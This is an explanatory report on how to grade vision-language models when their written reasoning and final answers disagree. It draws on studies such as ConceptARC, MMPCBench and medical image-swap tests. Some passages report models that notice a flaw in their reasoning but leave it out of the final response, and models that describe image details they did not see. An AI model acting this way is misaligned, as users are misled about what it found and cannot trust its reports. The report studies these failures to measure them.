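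A low Match F1 can also result from a short explanation. GPT-5 wrote about five steps per question, while the reference averaged 11.6. Its precision was 0.925, but its recall was only 0.479. To fill the four-cell table, researchers would need each response's score and a threshold for counting its reasoning as right. They would have to check that threshold against human grades.

### A full table from ConceptARC

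ConceptARC is a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Guessing rarely works because the solver has to produce a whole grid instead of choosing an option.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 of these tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models received the grids as images or as text that used a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. They had to return a rule in words and a finished grid, which counted as right only if every cell was correct. In the settings described here, the models could run Python code.

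The researchers compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended and put it in one of three classes. An intended rule captures the designers' idea, an unintended rule works on all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule does not work on the examples. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. To measure reliability, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules, and the mean kappa was 0.70.

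The paper gives the percentage of each kind of rule separately for right and wrong grids. For a share of all tasks, these have to be multiplied by the share of tasks with that outcome. With text input, for example, 75.6% of o3's grids were right and 72.7% of those had an intended rule, so 55.0% of all tasks had both. Converted to numbers of tasks, the results for o3 in the 2026 version of the paper are:

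| Rule that o3 stated | Text input, right grid | Text input, wrong grid | Image input, right grid | Image input, wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 98 | 94 |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 27 | 62 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 15 | 156 |
| Missing or unclear | 0 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| **Total** | **363** | **117** | **140** | **340** |

With text input, 99 of o3's 363 right grids (27%) came with an unintended or incorrect rule. With images, 42 of 140 did (30%), so the rules behind its right answers were slightly worse. As shares of all 480 tasks, the same counts are 21% for text and 9% for images. The image share is lower only because o3 got far fewer grids right with images.

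The Wilson interval for the 27% is about 23% to 32%. This is somewhat too narrow because the 480 tasks consist of 160 sets of examples with three test grids each, and a model that misunderstands one set may fail on all three grids. Bowyer and colleagues warn that intervals which ignore such groups understate the uncertainty. The interval for Claude with images is much wider because Claude got only 33 grids right. It gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 13 of them, a rate of 39% with an interval from 25% to 56%.

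For people, the rate was about 7%. The human data came from an earlier study in which participants saw the puzzles as images and had to explain their solutions. The researchers collected rules only for right grids, so there is no full table for people. For nearly 19% of those grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, the human rate would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27% with text. That is unlikely, and leaving them out gives 9%. Still, the true difference between people and o3 may be smaller than the difference between 7% and 27%.

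### Why an unintended rule is not an error

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. The rule is odd but correctly describes every example, and Gemini had no way to tell from the examples that the colour numbers were arbitrary. Beger and colleagues therefore describe such rules as a mismatch with the intended human idea rather than as incorrect.

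Whether these rules count as correct reasoning depends on what a study is meant to measure, and the choice greatly changes the four-cell table. The table below shows o3's results with text input, excluding the three tasks with missing or unclear rules.

| | Right rule, right grid | Wrong rule, right grid | Right rule, wrong grid | Wrong rule, wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only intended rules count as right** | 264 | 99 | 11 | 103 |
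| **Unintended rules also count as right** | 340 | 23 | 72 | 42 |

Under the stricter definition, 27% of right grids have a wrong rule, compared with only 6% under the more lenient one. The number of right rules with a wrong grid rises from 11 to 72 under the lenient definition. In most of the additional 61 cases, o3 probably applied its rule correctly, since the researchers found that 98.1% of its grids with text input followed its stated rules. The grid can still be wrong because an unintended rule can fit all the examples but give a different result from the intended rule on the new grid.

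This differs from the bar-chart question, where correct reasoning can lead only to 8. A few examples can fit more than one rule, so a response can be reasonable and consistent but still wrong according to the reference solution.

An unintended rule can still be a weakness. A rule based on colour numbers would stop working if someone changed the numbers, even though the puzzle would look the same to a person. In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in ARC-AGI-1, a related but harder set of puzzles. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's training on puzzles in the usual number format. The symbols may also have been harder for the model to process, and the researchers did not classify the model's rules in this experiment.

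A model can also get the right grid by luck in these puzzles, even without answer options. In one task, the examples left only two plausible results, a light blue line at the top or on the right. Because o3's rule did not identify what determined the line's position, it would have produced the right grid about half the time. The formula for lucky guesses doesn't work here because the number of plausible results varies by task and nobody has counted them.

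### Testing whether the two rates differ

With images, o3 stated the intended rule in 192 tasks (40.0%) but produced the right grid in only 140 (29.2%). Both figures come from the same 480 tasks, so comparing them requires a test for paired data. Beger and colleagues used McNemar's test, which depends only on the tasks where the two grades disagree.

| Image input | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
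| **Intended rule** | 98 | 94 |
| **No intended rule** | 42 | 246 |

On 136 tasks, o3 either stated the intended rule or produced the right grid, but not both. Only these tasks show which was harder, since o3 succeeded at both on 98 others and at neither on the remaining 246. If o3 were equally good at the two, the 136 tasks should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. They split 94 to 42, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The 95% interval for the difference between the two success rates is 6.2 to 15.5 percentage points.

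This exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities directly. It tends to be too cautious when there are few disagreements, so Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for small samples, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred.

With images, the other two models also stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Claude stated the rule in 14.4% of tasks and produced the right grid in 6.9%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. With text, however, o3 stated the intended rule in 57.3% of tasks and produced the right grid in 75.6%. Accuracy alone therefore overstated o3's grasp of the intended rules with text and understated it with images.

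According to the same table, o3 stated the intended rule in 192 tasks with images but failed to produce a correct grid in 94 of them, or 49%. With text, it failed in 11 of 275, or 4%.

McNemar's test can't show that reasoning and answers match. If o3 had produced 94 mismatches in each direction, the two rates would be equal and the test would find no difference, even though the grades disagreed on 188 tasks. The number of mismatches in each direction therefore has to be reported as well. It can't be worked out from the averages, since with R = 0.400 and A = 0.292, anywhere from 10.8% to 40.0% of tasks could have had a right rule and a wrong grid. The actual figure was 19.6%.

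### How much the table changes between runs

Most of the ConceptARC results come from one response per task. To see how much the results would vary between runs, Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, three from each of the 16 groups of puzzles. These runs used text input without Python.

| Result over three runs | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
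| Right grids | 74.3% | 61.1% | 68.8% |
| Intended rules | 59.9% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Same grade for the grid in all three runs | 81.3% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Same class of rule in all three runs | 54.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% |

The overall rates were stable across runs, but individual responses varied. All three models stated the same class of rule in every run for only a little over half of the test grids. o3's grids varied less than its rules, so it sometimes reached the same result with an intended rule in one run and an unintended or incorrect rule in another.

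Some of this variation could come from annotators classifying rules differently, but the models' rules probably changed between runs too. Annotators who classified the same rule agreed about 85% of the time, while the classes assigned to rules from two runs of the same model matched only 66% to 71% of the time.

The researchers calculated confidence intervals for these rates by repeatedly drawing new samples from the three responses to each test grid. The interval for o3's accuracy, for example, was 70.8% to 77.8%. These intervals measure the variation between runs but not the effect of choosing different puzzles.

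## Right reasoning with a wrong answer: the typical errors

Given ConceptARC's puzzles as images, o3 produced a wrong grid in about half of the tasks for which it had stated the intended rule. Models also make simpler errors after reasoning correctly, especially on multiple-choice questions. The table gives an invented example of each, using the chart with bars of 12 and 20 and the options (A) 6, (B) 8, (C) 10 and (D) 32. Before looking for these errors, a grader has to rule out a scoring mistake, such as a program that recorded the wrong letter.

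| Error | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong option | Computes 8, picks (C) 10 | The result in the reasoning belongs to a different option from the one picked |
| Missing the last inference | Asked how many blocks of height 6 would cover the difference, computes 1.33 and picks 1 instead of 2 | The result is correct but does not yet answer the question |
| Following the letter instead of the content | Writes "8, so (B)", and still picks (B) after someone reorders the options and (B) becomes 10 | After a reordering, the answer keeps its letter and changes its content |
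| Abandoning a right conclusion | Computes 8, then rereads bar B as 22 and picks (C) 10 | The right result appears before a later step replaces it |
| Noticing a problem without reporting it | Notes that the chart has no bar B, then picks (B) anyway | A doubt in the reasoning is missing from the final response |

### Choosing the wrong option

One *IQBench* puzzle shows figures in two rows and three columns. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly worked out that the pattern was a horizontal mirror reflection, but it picked option F when the answer was A. Pham and colleagues suggest it probably misinterpreted the pictures in the options. It could also have found the right picture and written the wrong letter.

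A grader can tell a misread image from a wrongly written letter only if the reasoning describes the chosen picture. If o4-mini had described picture F incorrectly, it would have misread the image, and a grader who checks every step would mark the reasoning wrong. If it had described picture A and then written F, the reasoning would be right and only the letter wrong. Researchers can help graders distinguish the two errors by asking the model to describe each option before it chooses.

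The error is easier to spot when the options are text. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) used a model judge that converts the option letter into the option's content before comparing it with the reasoning's conclusion. The conversion works only if the prompt gives the options in words. In the mirror puzzle, a judge without the image would have to compare "a mirror reflection" with "F".

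### Missing the last inference

In a physics problem from *IQBench*, o4-mini calculated a force of 49.05 N but picked (A) 49 N instead of the correct option, (B) 50 N. The problem asked for the minimum force that would be enough, and 49 N is 0.05 N too little, so the model should have rounded up.

Unless the problem specified a value for the acceleration due to gravity, the correct option in this example depends on the value chosen as well as on the need to round up. Since 49.05 is 5 × 9.81, o4-mini probably used 9.81 m/s². Textbooks also use 9.8, which would give exactly 49 N, and 10, which would give exactly 50 N.

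Pham and colleagues call the reasoning in the mirror puzzle correct but the reasoning in the physics problem only partially correct. A stricter grader would call the physics reasoning incomplete because it omits the comparison between 49.05 N and the available forces. Whether the response counts as right reasoning with a wrong answer depends on whether the grader treats that comparison as part of the reasoning or part of the answer.

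Defining reasoning too broadly or too narrowly causes problems. If it includes everything up to the choice of a letter, almost every wrong answer involves a reasoning error, and this cell of the four-cell table contains only slips in writing down the chosen letter. If reasoning can stop at any correct intermediate result, a response that correctly read the bars as 12 and 20 and then guessed would count as right reasoning.

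Graders can treat the reasoning as complete once it states a result that would answer the question without the answer options. For the bar chart, "8" is such a result, and picking (B) is part of answering. For the mirror puzzle, the result would be a description of the missing figure. For the physics problem, 49.05 N is the exact threshold, so it would fully answer an open question about the minimum force. But if the question asks which of several forces is sufficient, the reasoning is incomplete until it compares them with the threshold. Graders therefore need the exact wording of the question as well as the model's working.

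Where the model rounds can also affect the grade. If it writes "49.05 N, so 49 N is enough" in its reasoning, the grader can see a false step. If it writes only "49.05 N" and then picks 49 N, every written statement is true. Unless the graders agree beforehand which steps a complete solution must include, they could grade the same mistake as wrong reasoning in the first response and as right reasoning with a wrong answer in the second.

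### Following the letter instead of the content

A model may also copy an option letter from its reasoning into its answer without checking what the letter stands for. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with multiple-choice questions about videos. After a model had written its reasoning and answer, the researchers shuffled the options and asked it to answer again, giving it the same video and its original reasoning.

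They measured the result with the option-shuffling consistency rate:

consistency rate = questions where the model picks the same answer before and after shuffling ÷ all questions

After the options are shuffled, "the same answer" means the same content, usually under a new letter. Suppose a model's reasoning ends "the difference is 8, so (B)", and the shuffled options are (A) 32, (B) 10, (C) 8 and (D) 6. The model is consistent if it picks (C), but if it follows the letter and picks (B), its answer is 10, which contradicts its subtraction.

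Huang and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without their proposed remedy. The first was trained on worked examples of reasoning. The second had the same training followed by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers and does not grade its reasoning.

| Training | TempCompass | MMVU | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 5.9% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
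| Worked examples, then outcome-based reinforcement learning | 10.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |

Some of these rates are lower than guessing would produce. With four options, a model that guessed blindly after the shuffle would match its first answer 25% of the time. A model that always repeated its original letter would match it 0% of the time if the shuffle moved every option, and about 25% of the time if the shuffle was random and could leave the chosen option in place. Rates of 5.9% and 12.5% therefore suggest that something steered the model away from its first answer. Huang and colleagues blame phrases in the reasoning such as "thus the answer is (C)", which tie the conclusion to a letter.

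This test shuffles the options after the model has written its reasoning, so a phrase such as "the answer is (C)" becomes false, and the model has to choose between the letter and the content in its own text. Users rarely reorder options at that point, so a model can do badly on this test and still answer consistently in normal use. Removing the letters from the reasoning before shuffling would show whether the model can find the right option from the content alone.

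Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained models have partly lost the ability to get from correct reasoning to the correct answer. But their consistency rate covers all questions, including those with wrong reasoning. A model whose reasoning led to a wrong answer would still count as consistent if it gave that answer. To support their conclusion, they would need a separate rate for the questions with correct reasoning.

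### Abandoning a right conclusion

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct a mistake, but also more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* using three open VLMs (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1). They cut the reasoning at natural breaks such as commas, full stops and line breaks, prompted the model to answer immediately, and compared these early answers with the answer after the full reasoning.

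Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, final accuracy was more than two percentage points below its peak.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* used GPT-5 to classify the errors that Vision-R1 made after its full reasoning. GPT-5 attributed 55.23% of them to misreading the image and 33.05% to faulty logic. An error counted as recoverable if Vision-R1 gave the correct answer at any earlier stopping point. Recoverable misreadings made up 32.35%, probably of all errors. The paper's wording could also mean 32.35% of the misreadings, but similar figures in Tian's slides for the paper add up only as shares of all errors. If 32.35% is a share of all errors, stopping earlier could have recovered about 59% of the misreadings.

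This measure is generous because the model gets many chances to be right. A model that wavered between two options would probably give the correct one at some point. Tian and colleagues therefore also report stricter rates, each measured at a single fixed stopping point.

| Share of the reasoning completed before the stop | Errors recovered |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
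| 80% | 7.6% |
| Any of these four points | 15.4% |

Even the stricter rates count only the answers gained by stopping early, not those lost because the model needed more reasoning to get them right. The accuracy curve includes both effects, which is why the net benefit of stopping at the best point was only a little over two points on the two benchmarks named above. The researchers also needed the correct answers to identify the recoverable errors, so a user without those answers would not know when to interrupt.

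In the first of two examples in Tian's slides, a model had to add up the American profits of the top three industries on a chart. The correct total was 20.5 million. When it reasoned in full, the model added 7.4, 7.2 and 8.1 to get 22.7. When the researchers stopped it after it had listed the profits of just one industry, it answered 20.5. In the second example, the model counted five white cats in a photograph of four, but answered four when stopped after describing only two.

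The model had not written a sound argument for the right answer before the interruption in either example. It had listed only one of three profits in one and two of four cats in the other, so the correct total must have come from something other than the written steps, possibly a quick impression of the image or luck. Both original responses also misread the image, so a grader would classify them as wrong reasoning with a wrong answer. Most of the recoverable errors that Tian and colleagues report are misreadings too. The experiment shows that a model can lose a right answer as it reasons, but it doesn't measure how often a model writes a sound argument and then abandons it.

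To find these errors, a grader has to look for a correct result that a later passage replaces. Suppose a model correctly works out 8 from a bar chart but then answers 10. If it changed the result because it reread bar B as 22, its final argument is wrong, even though an earlier version was right. If it gave no reason for the change, its reasoning is still right and the answer contradicts it. Graders can judge the last conclusion that the reasoning supports and separately record whether an earlier one was correct.

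Tian and colleagues think the models gradually stop using the image. Vision-R1's attention to the image, measured by the weight given to image tokens, fell as it wrote more. Attention is an imperfect measure of what a model uses, but the researchers also showed the image again at intervals, which raised average accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. This is better evidence that some of the errors occurred because the models stopped using the image.

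### Noticing a problem without reporting it

When a question is flawed, the right answer may be that it can't be answered. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,146 flawed questions, such as one about skull anatomy paired with a geometric diagram. A good response would point out the mismatch. For five models, a panel of three model judges checked separately whether the reasoning and the final response identified a flaw.

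On average, the reasoning identified a flaw in 47% of the questions, while the final response identified one in only 28%. When the reasoning had identified a flaw, the final response left it out 46% of the time. This omission rate was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Gemini 3 Pro, 37% for Gemini 3 Flash, 63% for GLM-4.6V and 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. The models differed little in how often their reasoning identified a flaw, so most of the difference between their final responses came from how often they left out a flaw that the reasoning had identified.

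The judges required an explicit statement that something was wrong with the question, so a final response that silently corrected the flaw counted as failing to mention it, even though some users would have found that response helpful. Every question in the benchmark is flawed, so it can't be used to measure how often a model's reasoning raises a false doubt that the model is right to drop. Claude's figure is probably based on a summary of its reasoning.

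### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues report a high rate of right reasoning with a wrong answer for Video-R1-7B, an open model trained to reason about videos. On MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level video questions, 18.4% of its responses fit this pattern, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a right answer.

The paper also gives the model's accuracy on MMVU as 62.9%. If both results cover the same responses, about half of the model's wrong answers followed right reasoning, and its reasoning was right 78.8% of the time (62.9 − 2.5 + 18.4), about 16 percentage points more often than its answers. But Huang and colleagues do not explain who or what graded the reasoning, or whether incomplete reasoning could count as right, so lenient grading could account for much of the 18.4%.

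A wrong answer contradicts complete and correct reasoning, so any response that combines the two is inconsistent. In studies of consistency, the share of responses that are both inconsistent and wrong is therefore an upper limit on this kind of mismatch, as long as the judge finds every contradiction.

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to extract the conclusion of the reasoning and compare it with the final answer, without telling it the correct answer. GPT-5 also counted a response as inconsistent if the reasoning reached no conclusion. Across several models and tasks, when the two disagreed, the final answer was correct more often than the reasoning's conclusion. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia and colleagues) found inconsistency in 19% of responses across five benchmarks at the end of outcome-based training, including about 6% with right answers.

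| Study and test | Right answer that the reasoning does not support | Wrong answer after right reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | 12.9% | At most 3.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, average of five benchmarks | About 6% | At most about 13% |

All three rows describe 7-billion-parameter models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, so model size alone can't explain why the first two show opposite results. The tasks were very different. PuzzleVQA has simple visual patterns with a missing colour, number, shape or size, while MMVU requires specialist knowledge. The graders also had different instructions. In Tian's slides, a model judge found a conflict between reasoning and answer in 12.33% of Vision-R1's errors, far less than the half implied for Video-R1-7B. So the 18.4% is better read as one model's result on one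 test than as a typical rate.

### What right reasoning is worth when the answer is wrong

Accuracy can understate what a model worked out. In the mirror puzzle, o4-mini found the pattern but scored the same as a model that had understood nothing. Researchers testing whether models can recognise such patterns should give credit for this reasoning or use an open question without lettered options. They should do neither when testing whether a model can complete the task, because choosing the option is part of the task.

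Correct reasoning helps the model's users only if they read it. A program that passes only the option letter to the next stage will pass on F. A person who sees "the difference is 8" next to "(C) 10" can correct the answer in seconds, but would need to understand the physics problem to notice that 49 N is too low.

When a model's reasoning contradicts its answer, a reader can't assume that the reasoning is correct. On Huang's figures for Video-R1-7B, replacing each contradicted answer with the conclusion of the reasoning could raise accuracy by up to 15.9 percentage points (18.4 gained minus 2.5 lost). On Cao's figures for PuzzleVQA, the same change would gain at most 3.6 points and could lose up to 12.9. A contradiction is a good reason to check the image or ask the model again, but developers would need to test the model on the task in question before using its reasoning to replace its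 answers.

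## Wrong reasoning with a right answer: the typical errors

In *MathVista*, Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had sound explanations for its right answers. They hired online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to grade both the answer and the explanation in 250 of Bard's responses to maths questions about images. The workers could see the question, the image and the correct answer.

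| Answer | Explanation | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Partly wrong | 6.8% |
| Right | Wholly wrong | 8.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44.6% |
| All other combinations, including right answers with right explanations | | 40.5% |

In total, 14.9% of the responses had a right answer with a flawed explanation. Bard's accuracy was 34.8% on the 1,000 questions that Lu and colleagues used to compare models. If it was about as accurate on the 250 graded questions, roughly 43% of its right answers had flawed explanations. Physicians found a somewhat lower rate, 35.5%, for GPT-4V on medical images, though the questions and graders were very different.

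The workers also recorded why explanations were wrong. Of the wrong explanations, 49.6% contained invented facts. But most of the wrong explanations came with wrong answers, so this figure doesn't show which errors tend to leave the answer right. The errors below are therefore not listed by frequency.

### False details that do not affect the answer

One *MathVista* question showed the graph of a function, a horizontal line, and asked whether the function was polynomial, trigonometric, exponential or logarithmic. Lu and colleagues had Bard describe the image, then gave GPT-4 the description but not the image. Bard's description included a made-up label, "y=3", and said that the line crossed the vertical axis at 3. GPT-4 correctly answered that the function was constant and therefore polynomial. The made-up label did not affect the answer, because a horizontal line at any height is the graph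 of a constant function.

A grader can recognise this kind of error by replacing the false detail with the true one and rereading the argument. If every later step still holds and the conclusion is the same, the argument did not depend on the detail.

Uppaal and colleagues measured how often models make false statements about an image, whether or not the answer depends on them. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first writes a detailed description of the image to refer to. It then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception, which describes the image, or reasoning, which draws conclusions. Finally, it checks each perception step against the image. The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

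unfaithful perception rate = false perception steps ÷ all perception steps

To check the judge, two people annotated 300 responses from a small VLM. The researchers compared the judge's labels with the human ones using an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and considered anything above 0.6 acceptable. The judge scored 0.93 for separating perception from reasoning, but only 0.69 for deciding whether the perception steps were true. The second score was 0.66 without the preliminary description of the image.

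The researchers tested ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, on MMVP, a benchmark of visual perception. The judge marked 8.4% of its perception steps as false. The share of responses with at least one false step must be higher if most responses contain several perception steps. With five steps per response and errors spread at random, it would be about 36%. The 8.4% also combines responses with right and wrong answers, so it can't fill the bottom left cell of the four-cell table, which counts right answers with wrong reasoning.

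*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of visual claims with the accuracy of final answers in 7,000 responses from seven small open VLMs. The answer was right 87.8% of the time when GPT-4o judged the visual claims accurate, and 26.9% of the time when it did not. By these figures, about 29% of right answers came without accurate visual claims, although some of those responses may have described nothing specific in the image.

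The real link between accurate descriptions and right answers may be weaker than this. The paper lists the question, the correct answer and the model's response as the judge's inputs, but not the image. The judge may therefore have marked a description as false because the answer was wrong.

### Errors that cancel

In the bar-chart example, the true heights are 12 and 20, and one response reads them as 10 and 18. Both readings are two units too low, so the difference is still 8. Correcting only one reading would make the answer wrong, giving a difference of 6 or 10.

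| Reading corrected | Heights used | Difference | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 and 18 | 8 | (B), right |
| Bar A only | 12 and 18 | 6 | (A), wrong |
| Bar B only | 10 and 20 | 10 | (C), wrong |
| Both | 12 and 20 | 8 | (B), right |

A grader can tell cancelling errors from harmless ones by correcting one error and checking whether the answer changes. The answer stays right if the error was harmless, but becomes wrong if a second error was cancelling it out. A grader who stops at the first wrong step could miss the second error and be unable to explain why the answer is right.

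The two errors can also be of different kinds. A response might misread bar B as 22 and then write that 22 minus 12 is 8. The misreading and the subtraction error cancel, which is harder to notice because the grader has to check both the image and the arithmetic.

Errors with a common cause are more likely to cancel than unrelated ones. A model that misplaces the bottom of the chart's scale by two units will misread every bar by the same amount, but still get the differences between bars right. A question about the total would expose the mistake, because bars of 12 and 20 read as 10 and 18 add up to 28 instead of 32. A model that reads every bar at half its height would get ratios right and differences wrong. Researchers who suspect this kind of error can ask a second question about the same image that combines the values differently.

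### Eliminating options

Eliminating options can be sound reasoning. In the bar-chart question, the difference can't be 32, because neither bar is that tall. A response that gave equally good reasons to reject 6 and 10 would have proved that the answer is 8. It would count as right reasoning, even if the reference solution used subtraction.

The reasoning is faulty when the response rejects an option without a good reason. Suppose it correctly rules out 32, then writes that 6 "looks too small" and 10 "looks too large", and picks (B). Only the first rejection has any support. If the model was guessing among the remaining three options, it had a one in three chance of being right.

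A grader can recognise elimination by covering the answer options and checking whether the argument still produces an answer, as one that calculates the difference still gives 8. If the argument does rely on elimination, the grader has to check every rejection, because a single unsupported one leaves the conclusion unproved. Nyandwi and colleagues had their judge label the direction of each argument, with "backward" for those that start from the answer options and work back to justify one.

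Open questions can also allow elimination if they include hints. *GuessBench* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a guessing game from Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The model has to name a player's construction from an image and a hint. For "caterpillar", the hint shows that the word has 11 letters and reveals a few of them, such as an "r" in fifth place and an "i" in seventh. A model could misidentify parts of the construction and still find the word from the letters. GPT-4o named 17.6% of the constructions from the hint alone, 22.6% from the image alone and 57.8% from both. The hint might therefore have led to some right answers despite poor descriptions of the image, though these figures don't show how often.

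### Knowing the answer without the image

A model can sometimes answer from general knowledge or the wording of the question. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the *MathVista* questions without the images. On textbook questions, it scored 46.2%, almost as high as Bard's 48.7% with the images. On maths word problems, where the image often contains the numbers, it scored only 8.6%, compared with Bard's 29.6%. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it suggests that many of the textbook questions didn't require the image.

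A model can give a sound argument from general knowledge alone. If a question beside a diagram of the heart asks what the heart does, the argument doesn't need to mention the diagram. The reasoning becomes faulty if the model presents its general knowledge as something it saw in the image.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for this problem in medical questions. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two with extra medical training, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question three times: with the real image, a plain grey image, and a random image from the same benchmark. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the three models.

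| Benchmark | Real image | Grey image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA (tissue under a microscope) | 56–62% | 48–52% | 56–65% |
| PMC-VQA (various medical images) | 44–57% | 29–48% | 25–44% |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 55–62% | 45–53% | 43–49% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 54–63% | 44–51% | 45–49% |

On PathVQA, the models did about as well with the wrong image as with the real one. One scored nine points higher with the wrong image, but with only 100 questions this difference could be due to chance. The image mattered more on PMC-VQA, where swapping the images reduced the accuracy of the version without medical training from 50% to 25%.

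The researchers also checked whether the models described the image in detail when their answers didn't depend on it. They counted a response as making a visual claim if it used the language of observation, such as "visible" or "irregular", and added something not in the question. Depending on the model, 68% to 74% of responses made such a claim. Between 38% and 43% of all responses made a visual claim and kept the same answer after the swap, or 53% to 61% of those with a visual claim. The researchers' plain-language summary, Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, describes the 38% to 43% as a share of visual claims, but the paper's tables show it is a share of all responses.

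In one example, one model was shown an abdominal CT scan and asked whether the liver was normal. It described the liver's size and shape and concluded that the liver was normal. The researchers then replaced the scan with a chest X-ray. The model noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still wrote that the liver appeared normal in size and shape, and gave the same answer.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. The correct answer may be the same for both images, especially when the question asks whether something is normal. Zafar and colleagues call these cases "hallucinated visual reasoning", but they count visual claims without checking whether the claims are true, so some responses may have described the real image accurately. The count also includes responses with wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often wrong reasoning accompanies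 a right answer.

In the same paper, the version without medical training was right on 56.5% of questions with the real image. On 26.8% of questions, it was right with the real image and wrong with the swapped one. It was therefore right with both on 29.7% of questions, which is 53% of those it got right with the real image. The same calculation gives 52% and 61% for the other two models. These shares include answers that stayed right by luck or because the replacement image supported the same answer, so the models may have been able to reach fewer than half of their right answers without a relevant image.

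*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses a similar name for a different measure, based on whether the model repeats its visual claims when the image is removed. This tests the reasoning more directly, because if a model describes the same irregular growth without the image, the description can't have come from the image.

Graders who have only the written response can look for descriptions that would fit almost any image of the same kind. "Normal size, shape and density" could describe most healthy livers, while "a dark spot near the upper edge" can be checked against the scan. A healthy liver may have nothing more specific to describe, so a vague description doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. The grader should check by running the question again with a blank or different image.

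A phrase such as "let me check the figure again" is also weak evidence that a model is re-examining the image. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested this by letting models reason about an image, then replacing it with one that looked similar but had a different meaning. The models mostly failed to notice the change, and accuracy fell by up to 60%.

### Luck

Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label a response a "lucky guess" if its answer was right but its reasoning was invalid or irrelevant. They compared four "thinking" VLMs, trained to reason at length, with three "instruct" VLMs, which lacked that training. The thinking models were versions of Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.1V, and the instruct models were versions of the first three. They report each group's lucky guesses as a share of all its responses. Dividing that share by the group's accuracy gives the share of its right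 answers that were lucky guesses.

| Benchmark | Thinking models: share of all responses | Thinking models: share of right answers | Instruct models: share of all responses | Instruct models: share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 15.1% | 41% | 5.1% | 17% |
| MathVista | 11.9% | 15% | 27.0% | 41% |
| MMMU | 11.5% | 19% | 18.3% | 35% |

The label covers every kind of error in this section, not only lucky guesses. It would also apply to a model that got the answer without guessing but made up its description of the image.

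Chance could explain some of these rates but not others. On VisualPuzzles, the thinking models were wrong 63.5% of the time. Each puzzle has four options, so lucky guesses could make up about 21% of their responses, more than the 15.1% with the label. On MathVista, nearly half of the questions have no options, and random choices score only 17.9%. At that success rate, and given how often the instruct models were wrong, lucky guesses would make up about 7% of their responses, far less than the 27.0% with the label.

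Short explanations may account for part of the rest. The judge flagged skipped necessary steps in 49.3% of the instruct models' MathVista responses, compared with 23.2% for the thinking models. If the judge treated missing steps as invalid reasoning, some of the "lucky guesses" were right answers with too little working. The researchers checked 120 of the judge's annotated responses by hand, but all came from text-only models, so the accuracy of the labels for VLMs is uncertain.

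In a response that is right by luck, the written steps leave more than one answer open and don't explain the final choice. A response might correctly establish that bar B is taller than bar A, which rules out none of the four options, and then pick (B). Running the question several times can help confirm that the model guessed, because a guessing model will often give different answers. But a model that habitually chooses the same letter could guess (B) every time, so researchers should also shuffle the options.

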